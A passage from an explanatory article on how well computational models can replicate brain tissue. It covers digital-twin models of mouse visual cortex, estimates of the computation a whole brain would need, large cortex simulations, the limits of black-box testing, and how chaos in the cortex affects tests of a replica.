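where $\hat r_i(t)$ is the predicted response of neuron $i$, $p_i$ is the point in the scene to which the neuron responds, $f_k$ is the $k$th feature and $w_{ik}$ is its weight.

Wang and colleagues trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. They then froze it and fitted only the other three parts to each new mouse. They needed much less recording from each new mouse because the core had already learned what the mice had in common.

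They scored the predictions against the noise ceiling:

$$CC_{norm} = \frac{\text{correlation between predicted and recorded responses}}{\text{highest correlation that a perfect model could reach}}$$

With the shared core, less than 30 minutes of video was enough for the median neuron in each new mouse to score above 0.65. Networks trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour. For the MICrONS mouse, the median score with the shared core ranged from 0.58 to 0.76 across recording sessions, compared with 0.48 to 0.65 for networks trained on one session alone. When squared, the shared-core scores correspond to 34 to 58 per cent of the variance that a perfect model would have explained.

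These scores are close to the noise-corrected median of 0.60 for one recent model of the retina, but the tolerance here is looser because calcium signals rise and fall much more slowly than spikes. Two neurons that fire the same number of spikes with different timing can look nearly identical.

Wang and colleagues tested their network on a wider range of stimuli than most work on the retina has used. They trained it only on natural videos, then tested it on still images, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving dots and visual noise. For the striped patches, 16 minutes of natural video from a new mouse was enough for a median score above 0.55. The network also predicted which orientation each neuron preferred, with a median error of 4 degrees for the 11 per cent of neurons with the strongest preferences and 7 degrees for the top 43 per cent.

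*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes a way to test such models further. Researchers recorded how neurons responded to 5,100 natural images, trained a network on the responses, used it to design new images, and showed those to the same neurons. This can reveal errors that a random selection of natural images would miss, because the network makes unusual predictions for the new images.

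### Why the model cannot replace the tissue

Wang's model takes as input a video and measurements of the mouse's eyes and running, whereas the living tissue receives spikes along axons from the thalamus and other parts of the cortex. The model therefore performs some of the processing of the retina and thalamus as well as the cortex, and has no inputs for the fibres that enter the tissue. If the model replaced the cubic millimetre of tissue in the brain, it would need a camera and an eye tracker, and could use almost none of the signals the rest of the brain sent to it.

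The noise ceiling partly hides this problem. When researchers repeat the same video, some of the variation in a neuron's responses comes from changing signals elsewhere in the brain. For a model that receives only the video and a few measurements of behaviour, most of these signals count as noise, but a replica of the tissue would receive them as inputs.

Suppose the video accounts for 40 per cent of the variance in a neuron's responses, signals from other areas for another 40 per cent, and true randomness for the rest. A perfect model of the response to the video would reach its ceiling while explaining only half of the variance that a replica with the full interface could. In Wang's study, removing the part of the network that used running and pupil size reduced accuracy by only 2.8 per cent. This could mean that the animal's state has little effect on these neurons, or that running and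 pupil size capture little of that state.

The model's outputs are also incomplete. Wang and colleagues recorded only excitatory neurons, so the model leaves out the inhibitory ones. It also predicts calcium signals, whereas a replacement would have to send spikes along the axons that leave the tissue.

Neurons in the model have no effect on one another. Silencing a living neuron may change how the neurons that receive its signals respond, but deleting a neuron from the trained model leaves its predictions for all the others unchanged, because it predicts each neuron's response separately from shared features. The model would therefore fail a test like the one the worm atlas provides.

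Even so, the model's weights contained some information about the tissue's structure. Using a neuron's 512 weights, a simple classifier correctly identified its visual area, out of four, 68 per cent of the time (chance was 25 per cent) and its shape type, out of 11, 32 per cent of the time (chance was 9 per cent). Wang and colleagues report that other MICrONS studies used the weights to predict which neurons connect, beyond what could be predicted from their physical closeness.

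### Estimates from image classifiers

Visual cortex has also served as a basis for the functional method, but with image classifiers in place of models of neurons. A classifier assigns a photograph to a category, such as a breed of dog. Scaling up from a classifier gives:

$$\text{FLOP/s for the brain} \approx \frac{\text{operations per image} \times \text{images per second}}{\text{share of visual cortex's work} \times \text{visual cortex's share of the brain}}$$

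Carlsmith's example classifier uses about $10^{10}$ operations per image. At ten images a second, it needs $10^{11}$ FLOP/s. For illustration, suppose that visual cortex does a tenth of the brain's work. If classifying images is a tenth of what visual cortex does, the estimate for the brain is $10^{13}$ FLOP/s. If it is a thousandth, the estimate is $10^{15}$ FLOP/s. Nobody has measured this share, so the estimate depends mostly on a guess.

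Eric Drexler, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, made similar comparisons between narrow AI systems and parts of the brain in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that a system running at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s would probably exceed the brain's basic functional capacity. His argument also depends on judging how much of the brain's work a narrow system does.

Classification is probably a small share of what visual cortex does. Visual cortex also helps us judge depth, follow moving objects and guide our hands. Classifiers can make mistakes that people would not, such as changing their answer after an alteration to the image that is too small for a person to notice. A similar score on a photograph test doesn't show that the classifier produces the outputs that visual cortex sends to the rest of the brain. An estimate based on the classifier could also be too high, because a better-designed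 classifier might need far less computation.

Carlsmith takes these estimates only as weak evidence that his main range for the brain, $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s, isn't much too low. That range is 100 to 1,000,000 times what the classifier needs in the example above.

### Simulating a mouse cortex

Other researchers simulate the cortex from its individual neurons and synapses. In November 2025, a team from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The Allen Institute's *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations Is Changing How We Study the Brain* describes a cortex at rest, with almost ten million neurons in 86 regions and 26 billion synapses. The team based the neurons' properties and connections on the institute's databases of real cells and wiring.

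GeekWire reports that each neuron had hundreds of compartments and that the computer took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. According to the website of Neulite, the program that ran the simulation, the neurons were "perisomatic". Such models put the active ion channels in or near the cell body and treat the dendrites as passive cables, so they leave out the dendritic spikes and NMDA currents that made single cortical neurons so hard to replicate.

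Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, cite an estimated speed of $7.31\times10^{15}$ FLOP/s for the mouse simulation. If that speed and the 32-fold slowdown come from the same run, simulating the cortex in real time would take

$$7.31\times10^{15} \times 32 \approx 2.3\times10^{17}\ \text{FLOP/s}.$$

Divided among 9 million neurons, this is about $2.6\times10^{10}$ FLOP/s per neuron, close to the $1.8\times10^{10}$ needed by the seven-layer network that copied one detailed neuron model. Scaling to a human brain by neuron count gives $2\times10^{21}$ FLOP/s, and scaling by synapse count gives about $9\times10^{20}$. The synapse-based estimate is probably the better guide, because most human neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with few connections.

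The simulation used less than 2 per cent of the 442 quadrillion operations a second that GeekWire reports for Fugaku. It is hard to use more because a program of this kind spends much of its time moving data.

Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the simulation at the Allen Institute, told GeekWire that it lacked plasticity, the effects of neuromodulators and detailed sensory input. Without that input, researchers can't test the simulation as Wang and colleagues tested their model, by checking its predictions of how particular neurons would respond to a new video. Wang's model predicts responses without simulating the circuit that produces them. The Fugaku simulation includes a circuit, but its neurons have not yet been shown to respond as a mouse's do.

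Arkhipov thought a model of the whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku. But he stressed that creating one "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate".

### Networks as large as a human brain

Simulations with simpler neurons can be much larger. *Digital Twin Brain (2023)* describes an earlier run on Japan's K computer that took 2,482 seconds to simulate one second of activity in a network of 1.86 billion neurons. Feng and colleagues report that the Digital Brain project had reached the size of a human brain by 2024, using 14,012 graphics processors. Their own simulator, CerebroSim, roughly doubled the number of synapses in September 2026.

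| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Average synapses per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| K computer network | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | 6,000 |
| Digital Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 560 |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | 2,900 |
| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 1,200 |

A team led by Markus Diesmann at Germany's Jülich research centre is preparing another simulation. According to Futurism's *Computer Brain*, the team has shown that a network of 20 billion neurons, about as many as in the human cortex, could run on the JUPITER supercomputer.

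CerebroSim gets the large-scale layout of its network from brain scans. Feng and colleagues divided the brain into about 20,000 small blocks, with 16 billion neurons in the cortex and 70 billion elsewhere. Scans that track water diffusing along bundles of axons gave the probability that neurons in one block would connect to another. The program then chose individual synapses at random and drew their strengths and delays from normal distributions. The neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire models, like those in the fruit fly simulation, with random background input. Synapses never change, because Feng and colleagues thought there was too little biological evidence to set learning rules for the whole brain.

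Fixed synapses also save memory. At eight bytes each, 100 trillion synapses would take up 800 terabytes. CerebroSim can instead regenerate a neuron's synapses from a short random seed whenever the neuron fires, much as Izhikevich's program regenerated its anatomy. In a test on a small part of the model, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22 per cent of the original. If learning changed the synapses, the program would have to store every change.

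Communication was the other main obstacle. The simulation ran as about 295,000 separate processes, and each had to send spikes to 19,000 others on average. The average message was 357 bytes, but network links work best with messages of several thousand bytes. Feng and colleagues combined messages travelling in the same direction and used the natural delays between neurons to send some early.

The simulation ran at $2.4\times10^{16}$ FLOP/s, about 1 per cent of the peak speed of the machines it used. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the links between processors, rather than processing speed, as the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains.

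We can't infer from this speed how much computation the network would need to run as fast as a living brain. Feng and colleagues report running times of nearly 50 minutes, but not how many seconds of brain activity they simulated in that time.

A network can have the right number of neurons and synapses and still not function like a brain. In the fruit fly model, randomly shuffling the connection strengths almost always stopped the taste of sugar from activating the feeding neuron. CerebroSim's individual synapses are random from the start, so a different seed would give a different network with the same statistics. There is no reason to expect either network to recognise a face or remember a name. The network also does not correspond to a particular person's brain, so there is no original whose outputs it could match.

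Feng and colleagues offer limited evidence of the simulation's realism. They show spikes from 5,638 neurons in the part of the cortex that handles touch. Firing is steadier under normal settings and more irregular and clustered under settings meant to represent epilepsy. They also acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and fMRI, which measures changes in blood flow. They expect better models of how neural activity affects blood flow to reduce this mismatch.

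Even if the model were right, researchers could not check it neuron by neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest recordings of the mouse cortex cover about a million neurons, roughly a tenth of the total. No method has recorded every spike from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain. Small errors could also matter a great deal. EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level* describes a model of one human cortical hemisphere in which the effects of a single extra spike spread almost as fast as the connections allow.

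The Allen Institute wrote in May 2026 that emulating a human brain was probably a few decades away, but scientists estimated that they could emulate a whole fruit fly or young zebrafish brain in three to eight years.

### How much computation a whole brain might need

The most cited estimates for a detailed model come from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*. They distinguish a simulation, which reproduces a system's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal processes that cause them at some level of detail. By their definition, isofunctional replication requires only a simulation. Their estimates are for emulation, and depend on how much detail the model includes:

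| Level of detail | What the program updates | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | $10^{13}$ connections between $10^8$ groups | 100 | $10^{15}$ |
| Spiking neurons | $10^{15}$ synapses between $10^{11}$ neurons | 1,000 | $10^{18}$ |
| Electrical activity within neurons | $10^{15}$ compartments with 10 variables each | 10,000 | $10^{22}$ |
| Metabolism | $10^{16}$ compartments with 100 chemicals each | 10,000 | $10^{25}$ |

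More detailed levels follow, ending with individual molecules at $10^{43}$ FLOP/s and then quantum effects, for which there is no estimate.

Two of these figures don't follow from their assumptions. Sandberg and Bostrom allow ten operations for each update of a spiking network, so updating $10^{15}$ synapses 1,000 times a second would take $10^{19}$ FLOP/s, not $10^{18}$. For electrical activity, they allow 1,000 operations per compartment per millisecond, which comes to $10^{21}$ FLOP/s, not $10^{22}$. The $10^{21}$ figure is also close to the $9\times10^{20}$ to $2\times10^{21}$ implied by the mouse simulation. Sandberg and Bostrom describe their inputs as order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable", so a factor of ten in either direction is within what they expected.

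The choice of level matters much more, since each row is at least a thousand times as demanding as the one before. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that a full human emulation should be possible before the middle of this century if models of electrical activity are detailed enough. Zanichelli and colleagues still describe how much biological detail is required as a central unresolved question.

Using the mechanistic method, Carlsmith estimates that performing the brain's tasks, though not reproducing its internal processes, takes $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s. He assumes that the brain's synapses receive a total of between $10^{13}$ and $10^{15}$ spikes each second, and that each spike takes between 1 and 100 operations to process. Multiplying the low figures together and the high figures together gives the two ends of the range. The range is lower than Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for spiking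 neurons mainly because they update every synapse every millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived. A typical synapse in Carlsmith's estimate receives at most about one spike a second, so a program that updates synapses only when spikes arrive can skip at least 99.9 per cent of those updates.

Estimates of the computation needed to determine when each neuron fires cover the same range. Using Hodgkin and Huxley's equations for every neuron would take about $10^{17}$ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is more than the brain's tasks require. Izhikevich's model falls in the middle of the range, and even simpler models updated less often might need only $10^{13}$ FLOP/s. Apart from the seven-layer network of Beniaguev and colleagues, Carlsmith sees little evidence that dendrites change these estimates dramatically.

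Learning adds computation that CerebroSim and the mouse simulation avoid. Carlsmith expects some kinds of learning to need little computation because they happen rarely. For example, an adult human brain seems to gain at most hundreds of new neurons a day, while something like $10^{14}$ spikes reach its synapses every second. Changes in synaptic strength happen more often. Several researchers he consulted favoured estimates based on gradient descent, the method most AI systems use to learn. Those estimates would roughly double the computation. A more elaborate model, in which each synapse has several variables that change at different speeds, might multiply it by 2 to 30.

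The minimum energy needed to erase a bit may provide an upper limit. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts allow at most

$$\frac{20}{3\times10^{-21}} \approx 7\times10^{21}\ \text{erasures per second}.$$

If the brain erases at least one bit for every FLOP that a computer would need to match it, this is also a limit on the FLOP/s required. That assumption could be wrong, because a computer might need many operations to imitate a physical process that erases few bits. Carlsmith does not consider the method conclusive, but thinks that matching the brain is unlikely to require more FLOP/s than the limit.

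Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than $10^{21}$ is needed. Moravec's estimate of $10^{14}$ falls inside Carlsmith's main range. Carlsmith warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have been more sympathetic to low figures than average, and that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

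### Comparing the estimates with present hardware

Nvidia's B200, a widely used AI accelerator, has a peak of about $2\times10^{15}$ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. LineShine, the Chinese supercomputer that ran CerebroSim, has 22,680 nodes. Feng and colleagues give a peak of $1.2\times10^{14}$ FLOP/s per node in 64-bit arithmetic, or about $2.7\times10^{18}$ FLOP/s for the whole machine. The B200 and LineShine peaks are not directly comparable because 64-bit arithmetic is more precise, but the difference this makes is small compared with the gaps between the estimates.

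| Estimate for the brain (FLOP/s) | One B200 | LineShine |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{15}$ (Carlsmith's "more likely than not"; groups of neurons) | 2 times the estimate | 2,700 times the estimate |
| $10^{18}$ (spiking neurons) | 500 times too slow | 2.7 times the estimate |
| $10^{22}$ (electrical activity within neurons) | 5 million times too slow | 3,700 times too slow |
| $10^{25}$ (metabolism) | 5 billion times too slow | 3.7 million times too slow |

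A machine can exceed one of these figures and still be unable to run the model it is based on. LineShine's peak is above $10^{18}$, but it ran CerebroSim's spiking network at only $2.4\times10^{16}$. Memory can be a tighter limit than speed. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a model based on groups of neurons needs 50 terabytes of memory. One B200 is fast enough for that model but has just under 200 gigabytes, so holding the model would take about 260 of them. Their estimate for a model of spiking neurons is 8,000 terabytes. LineShine has about 13,000 terabytes, but nearly 90 per cent of that is ordinary memory rather than the fast memory next to its processors.

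A simulated brain would also need inputs and outputs, and therefore some kind of body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate from earlier work on muscles that a detailed body would take about $10^{14}$ FLOP/s, and that surroundings convincing to all the senses would take several times as much. Both are negligible next to $10^{22}$ FLOP/s. But if Carlsmith's $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is enough for the brain, the body and its surroundings could need nearly as much computation as the brain.

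Sandberg and Bostrom used these figures to forecast when a million dollars would buy the $10^{18}$ FLOP/s needed to simulate spiking neurons. Their more optimistic trend gave 2019, and their more cautious one gave 2042. Carlsmith's prices from 2020 imply that a million dollars bought about $10^{16}$ FLOP/s, a hundredth of what the optimistic trend had predicted for 2019.

If $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is enough, a machine with one B200 that can't do everything a person can must lack suitable software, memory or training rather than arithmetic speed. But if the requirement is $10^{21}$ FLOP/s, even 100,000 B200s running at their peak would be five times too slow. We can't tell from the hardware comparison which estimate is right. A program that ran on $10^{15}$ FLOP/s and performed a wide range of human tasks as well and as quickly as people do would show that this was enough for those tasks, whether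 or not anything inside it resembled a brain.

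## Why small, isolated systems are easier to match

The retina and the lobster's stomach circuit have been easier to match than the worm or the mammalian cortex, largely because experimenters can isolate them and control much of their input.

### Testing from outside

Suppose a component has ten input lines, each either on or off in every time step. Ten steps contain 100 on-or-off values, so the number of possible input histories is

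$$2^{10 \times 10} = 2^{100} \approx 1.3\times10^{30}.$$

An experimenter testing a billion histories a second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all, and would still not know what the component does on the eleventh step.

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proved that no external experiment can identify a machine without a known limit on its number of internal states. If the longest test in a finite set has $N$ inputs, a different machine could pass every test by counting its inputs and changing its behavior only after the $N$th. For example, a neuron that fires on every other pulse needs one bit of memory. Another machine with ten more bits could do the same for 1,000 pulses and then stop firing permanently. Living tissue can change in a similar way after long use, when its synapses weaken with use or change through learning.

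A limit on the number of states makes complete testing possible, but often only in principle. Moore's example was a combination lock that does nothing unusual until it receives one particular sequence. The lock needs only about five states, but with ten on-off lines, a four-step combination has $2^{40}$ possibilities, and trying them all at one per second would take 35,000 years.

Engineers face this problem when they check whether a device with hidden workings meets a specification. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) explains that if the specification has $n$ states and the device has at most $m$, a finite set of tests can catch every fault. But the set grows exponentially with $m-n$. In the standard methods, each extra state multiplies the set's size by roughly the number of different inputs, which is 1,024 for ten on-off lines.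 One more bit of hidden memory can double the number of states, so testers rarely have good reason to assume that $m-n$ is small. Neuroscientists face a further difficulty because the hidden machine is living tissue, and they can't open it up and count its states.

Assumptions about structure can help more than a limit on size. Vaandrager and Melse let the tester choose a set of input sequences that together reach every state in the specification. They assume that every state of the device lies within $k$ further inputs of a state that one of these sequences reaches. They prove that two well-known families of tests, designed to catch faults in devices with up to $k$ extra states, also catch every fault under this broader assumption. With ten on-off input lines and $k=1$, tests designed for at most one extra state can therefore cover a device with about 1,000 times as many states as the specification.

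The proof applies to machines without randomness that testers can restart before each test, so it applies only loosely to neurons. The impostor that counts to 1,000 also breaks the assumption, unless the test sequences include a run of about 1,000 pulses. A tester who suspects that a component tires or learns has to deliberately include long histories.

Repetition within the component also reduces the work. If the ten-line component consists of ten separate, identical units that read one line each, a unit has only $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible histories over ten steps. Since the units run side by side, 1,024 runs test all of them. The retina has some of this regularity. Meister told Open Philanthropy that a model can capture the activity of a whole population of retinal cells more efficiently than by simulating every cell.

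Experimenters can also restrict the test domain to inputs that an animal is likely to meet, which leaves out most of the $2^{100}$ histories. But a replica may then rely on coincidences in those inputs. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, studied this problem with a simulated zebrafish larva that swims in response to moving stripes. Because they had the simulation's equations, they could check whether a model had found the right mechanism, which nobody can do with a real fish.

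The team used a language model to write and revise programs that predicted the activity of 36 neural units. The search favoured programs that made accurate predictions for three patterns of motion, and the team held back a fourth. The best unrestricted program beat standard forecasting methods on new recordings of the first three patterns but failed on the fourth. When the team supplied a list of which units were connected, the search found models that worked on the fourth pattern too. These models also recovered which connections were excitatory or inhibitory, and roughly how strong they were. In this simulation the list of connections was complete and no chemicals diffused outside them, so wiring was a better guide than it has been in the worm.

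### Components inside loops

A component's function is much easier to measure when its inputs don't depend on its outputs. Suppose that a component multiplies its input $x$ by $a$ and adds some noise $\eta$ to give its output $y$. The rest of the brain multiplies that output by $b$ and sends it back, along with any outside signal $u$:

$$y = ax + \eta, \qquad x = by + u$$

If there is no outside signal, $x$ always equals $by$, so the ratio of output to input in the recordings is $1/b$, whatever the value of $a$. An experimenter who took this ratio for the component's function would be mistaken, because it depends only on how the rest of the brain responds to the component.

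She can avoid the mistake by injecting a signal $u$ of her own and averaging over many trials, so that the noise cancels. As long as $ab$ is less than 1, the input then changes by $u/(1-ab)$ and the output by $au/(1-ab)$, so dividing the output change by the input change gives $a$. Signals in a real brain take time to travel round a loop, which helps to separate cause from effect, but each neuron belongs to many loops at once.

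Cortical recordings present the same problem. *Active filtering* (2025) describes the difficulty of telling whether a change in firing comes from distant inputs or local connections, and recommends combining stimulation with large-scale recording. *Responses to transient perturbation can distinguish intrinsic from latent criticality* (2025) raises a similar problem with statistical methods based on which neurons vary together, since neurons can vary together because they share an input or because they influence one another. Averaging the responses to repeated stimulation removes the effect of the shared input.

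*Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements* (2026) describes how random stimulation makes connections easier to estimate but disrupts the natural activity that made the circuit worth studying. According to *Towards principles of brain network organization and function* (2024), experimenters can stimulate single neurons in smaller animals and trace the effects, but in humans they stimulate whole regions.

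The simulated zebrafish shows that ranking models by accuracy alone can lead researchers to reject the correct one when inputs are missing. Lueckmann and colleagues ran the circuit's true equations without the visual signals that constantly drive the real activity. The equations settled to rest, and their predictions were worse than a naive forecast that activity would stay at its recent average.

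Knowing what to measure is also harder deep inside the brain. Meister told Open Philanthropy that researchers who study the senses control the stimulus, and researchers who study movement can measure muscle activity accurately. Both know that the quantity they are working with matters. Researchers who study spikes in the hippocampus don't know which features are essential and which are incidental to how the brain does the job. He also doubted that neuroscientists would manage to assign a function to each small region, because signals injected into one region turn up in many others.

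Taking a component out of its loops doesn't fully solve the problem, because removal can change how the component behaves. The lobster's stomach neurons, for example, stop firing in bursts without chemical signals from other ganglia. But a loop only determines which histories of inputs a component receives, not how it responds to them. A replica that matches the component's responses to all of those histories, including the chemical signals, will therefore also work inside the loop.

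### From matching parts to a matching whole

The same reasoning extends to a brain made entirely of replicas. Divide time into steps short enough that no signal passes from one component to another within a step. The output of component $i$ at the next step then depends only on the inputs it has received so far:

$$y_i(t+1) = f_i\big(x_i(0),\, x_i(1),\, \dots,\, x_i(t)\big)$$

Suppose every replica has exactly the same function $f_i$ as its original, and both systems start in the same condition and receive the same signals from outside. Their first outputs are then the same. If all outputs have been the same up to step $t$, every replica has received the same inputs as its original, so the outputs at step $t+1$ are the same too. By induction, the two systems match at every step.

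Replacing components with replicas also works when the components are noisy, provided each replica has the same probabilities for its next output as the original, given everything it has received and sent so far. The noise in different components must also be independent. A change in temperature or blood flow that affects many neurons together counts as an input, so the replicas need a way to receive it.

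The argument is valid, but it requires a perfect match over a complete interface, and real replicas have a tolerance. Suppose that in each millisecond, given the same past, the output probabilities of each replica differ from its original's by a total variation distance of at most $\varepsilon$. For 86 billion neurons over one second, the distances can add up to

$$86\times10^9 \times 1{,}000 \times \varepsilon = 8.6\times10^{13}\,\varepsilon.$$

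To guarantee a distance below 0.01 for the whole brain, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about $10^{-16}$. No experiment on a neuron could verify such a small difference, so the guarantee is useless in practice. The real distance might be much smaller than this worst case, and most single-spike differences might not matter.

What happens to small errors depends on feedback. Suppose that a replica adds an error of 0.001 at every step, and that feedback multiplies the existing error by $g$:

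$$e_{n+1} = g\,e_n + 0.001, \qquad e_0 = 0$$

With $g = 0.9$, the error levels off at 0.01, because at that size the feedback removes 0.001 in each step and the replica adds the same amount. With $g = 1.1$, the error after $n$ steps is $0.01\,(1.1^n - 1)$, which is 0.016 after ten steps but passes 1 at step 49. Making the replica ten times as accurate delays this only until step 73. If $g$ is below 1, the same improvement makes the final error ten times smaller.

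The lobster's stomach rhythm seems to be stable, since disturbances fade over a few cycles. In a mostly one-way system like the retina, an error also has few chances to feed back and grow. In the cortex, however, the evidence suggests that small errors tend to grow.

### One added spike

London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, recorded from neurons in the part of a living rat's cortex that handles whisker signals. They estimated that one extra spike in one neuron leads to about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it connects to. In separate recordings, a single spike detectably raised the firing rate of the local network.

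If each of the 28 spikes led to another 28, there would be 17 million extra spikes after five rounds. Activity in healthy cortex doesn't grow like this. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* notes that average activity must be stable, because firing rates in this area are low and random fluctuations don't set off bursts in which every neuron fires. An extra spike can therefore change which neurons fire, and when, while the overall level of activity stays about the same.

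London and colleagues used the amplification they measured to calculate that neurons' voltages must vary by about 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts for reasons unrelated to any stimulus. They concluded that the cortex probably carries information mainly in firing rates. They found very few of the large, fast voltage changes that could make precise timing reliable despite this noise.

Computer models suggest how such sensitivity can arise. Monteforte and Wolf (2010), in *Dynamical Entropy Production in Spiking Neuron Networks in the Balanced State*, simulated sparse random networks in which excitation and inhibition roughly cancel. In one set of simulations, 2,000 neurons each received connections from about 100 others and fired once a second on average. The neurons had no internal noise. Each had a phase $\theta$ that moved round a circle according to

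$$\tau\,\frac{d\theta}{dt} = (1-\cos\theta) + I(t)\,(1+\cos\theta),$$

where $I$ is the input and $\tau$ sets the speed. The neuron fires when $\theta$ reaches $\pi$.

The researchers calculated the network's Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast small differences grow or shrink. A difference along a direction with exponent $\lambda$ changes in proportion to $e^{\lambda t}$, so a positive exponent means growth. Here $\lambda$ corresponds to $\ln g$ in the example above. The networks had many positive exponents, so they were chaotic. Single neurons and fully connected networks were not chaotic. Tests on isolated neurons would therefore not show how errors grow in the network.

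At any moment a small group of neurons accounted for most of the instability, but the group kept changing, and over time nearly all the neurons took part about equally. Building a few critical neurons more accurately therefore wouldn't help.

Monteforte and Wolf found that the networks lost about one bit of information per neuron for every spike. Losing one bit means the range of states the network might be in has doubled. Sandberg applies this to a brain of 100 billion neurons that each fire about once a second, and estimates a loss of $10^{11}$ bits a second. On that estimate, keeping an exact simulation in step with a brain for one more second would take about one more bit about every neuron's starting state.

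The result depends on the neuron model. Earlier studies of leaky integrate-and-fire networks found irregular firing without chaos, so small differences shrank. Monteforte and Wolf attribute the contrast to how their own model describes the start of a spike, when a neuron is especially sensitive. Replacing one model with the other could therefore preserve irregular firing but change whether errors grow. The fruit fly brain model and the largest human-scale simulation both use leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, but their networks differ from those studied, so we can't infer from this finding whether they are too stable.

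### Why the fair test is statistical

A brain does not repeat its activity exactly. If two otherwise identical brains differed by one spike, their spike patterns would soon diverge, although neither would be a worse brain. It would be unreasonable to reject a replica for diverging in the same way. A fair test therefore compares probabilities rather than exact spike patterns, as it would for a single noisy neuron.

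Chaos may matter less for quick responses. Monteforte and Wolf cite a study of the whisker area of the rat's brain in which the first spike after the stimulus carried 83 per cent of the information about a whisker's movement. A replica could reproduce that spike, and so send the useful signal, before its activity drifted away from the original's.

Small errors can still make a replica fail a statistical test if they always go in the same direction. In the example with $g=0.9$, errors of 0.001 that are randomly positive or negative produce a total error that averages zero and is typically about 0.002. If the errors are always positive, they permanently shift the output by 0.01. This changes the output's distribution, so a test with enough data can detect it.

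Some of the variation that looks random may also have a cause that the experimenters missed. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from the whisker area while mice touched objects, and took account of the animals' whisker movements. More than 70 per cent of the spikes came in brief periods just after a touch. The number of spikes per touch varied less than it would if the spikes occurred independently at random, and often as little as possible. For example, if a neuron averages half a spike per touch, its count must vary because it can only be a whole number. The variance is at least 0.25, compared with 0.5 for independent random spikes. A replica of this neuron that fired independently at random would have the right average but vary too much.

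A test that measures only the average activity of a large population would be too coarse. *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* reports that stimulating a single neuron in the motor cortex can move a whisker, and that animals respond weakly but measurably when experimenters make one neuron in the whisker area fire a rapid series of spikes. A statistical test should therefore allow a stray spike but detect an unusual burst in one cell.

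Comparing probabilities requires repeated trials from the same starting condition, and nobody can reset a living brain. A person who takes a memory test twice may remember the questions. Researchers can compare average behaviour over many similar situations, but then they have to decide which situations are similar enough.

### Scaling from an unrepresentative part

Matching one part perfectly would still leave the problem of estimating the rest. Suppose that most of the brain needs the same amount of computation per cubic centimetre as the sample, but a fraction $f$ of its volume needs $k$ times as much. The true total is then larger than the scaled-up estimate by a factor of

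$$(1-f) + fk.$$

If a tenth of the brain needs 100 times as much computation for its size as the rest, the whole brain needs $0.9 + 0.1\times100 = 10.9$ times as much as an estimate scaled up from a sample of the rest. That tenth accounts for 92 per cent of the computation, and scaling up from a sample of it would give an estimate about nine times too high.

If a tenth of the nervous system were especially demanding to replicate, one random sample would miss that tenth nine times out of ten. It would take 29 independent random samples to reduce the chance of missing it below 5 per cent. Researchers' samples are also not random, because they start with parts they can reach, isolate and understand. These parts may have less feedback and learning than the rest, and taking more samples from the edges of the nervous system would not correct that bias.

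Estimates of the computation needed to match a cortical pyramidal cell vary widely. Meister told Open Philanthropy that a single simple unit can't capture everything the cell does, because its uppermost dendrites behave differently from the cell body. He thought two simple units would do fairly well, which would only double the computation for that cell. If a fifth of the brain's neurons needed this, the total would rise by 20 per cent. By contrast, the seven-layer network that copies a detailed model of a pyramidal cell needs more than a million times as much computation as Izhikevich's simple model.

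The disagreement is partly about the burden of proof. Meister starts with the simplest explanation and adds detail when the evidence requires it. He contrasts this with neuroscientists who imagine the most complicated way a cell could work and assume that nature uses it. His approach suits a first estimate, but he acknowledges that nobody clearly knows which phenomena a model of the cortex has to explain. A simple model may seem adequate because researchers have not yet tested it on the right phenomena.

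### Functional tests for emulations

In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) propose a broad set of tests for a future emulation of a particular person. They assume that such emulations will be possible and ask how builders should choose between a more detailed model and one that needs fewer resources. They use "fidelity" to mean how closely the emulation's characteristics match the original person's.

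Some tests would examine how often the simulated neurons fire, how the intervals between spikes are distributed, which neurons fire together, and how the network responds to stimuli. Others would give the emulated person mazes, memory tasks, language tests, planning puzzles and questions about personal memories. The aim is to match the original's scores, including the poor ones, so if the person had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too.

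These tests suit a chaotic system because they compare statistics and abilities and don't require the same spikes at the same times. They could also expose errors in the simulation method. Linssen and Koene note that time steps that are too long can make simulated neurons fire in synchrony when they shouldn't. They suggest running versions of an emulation with different time steps and numerical precision, then comparing the results. If the scores stop changing as the steps get shorter, the step length is probably adequate for those tests.

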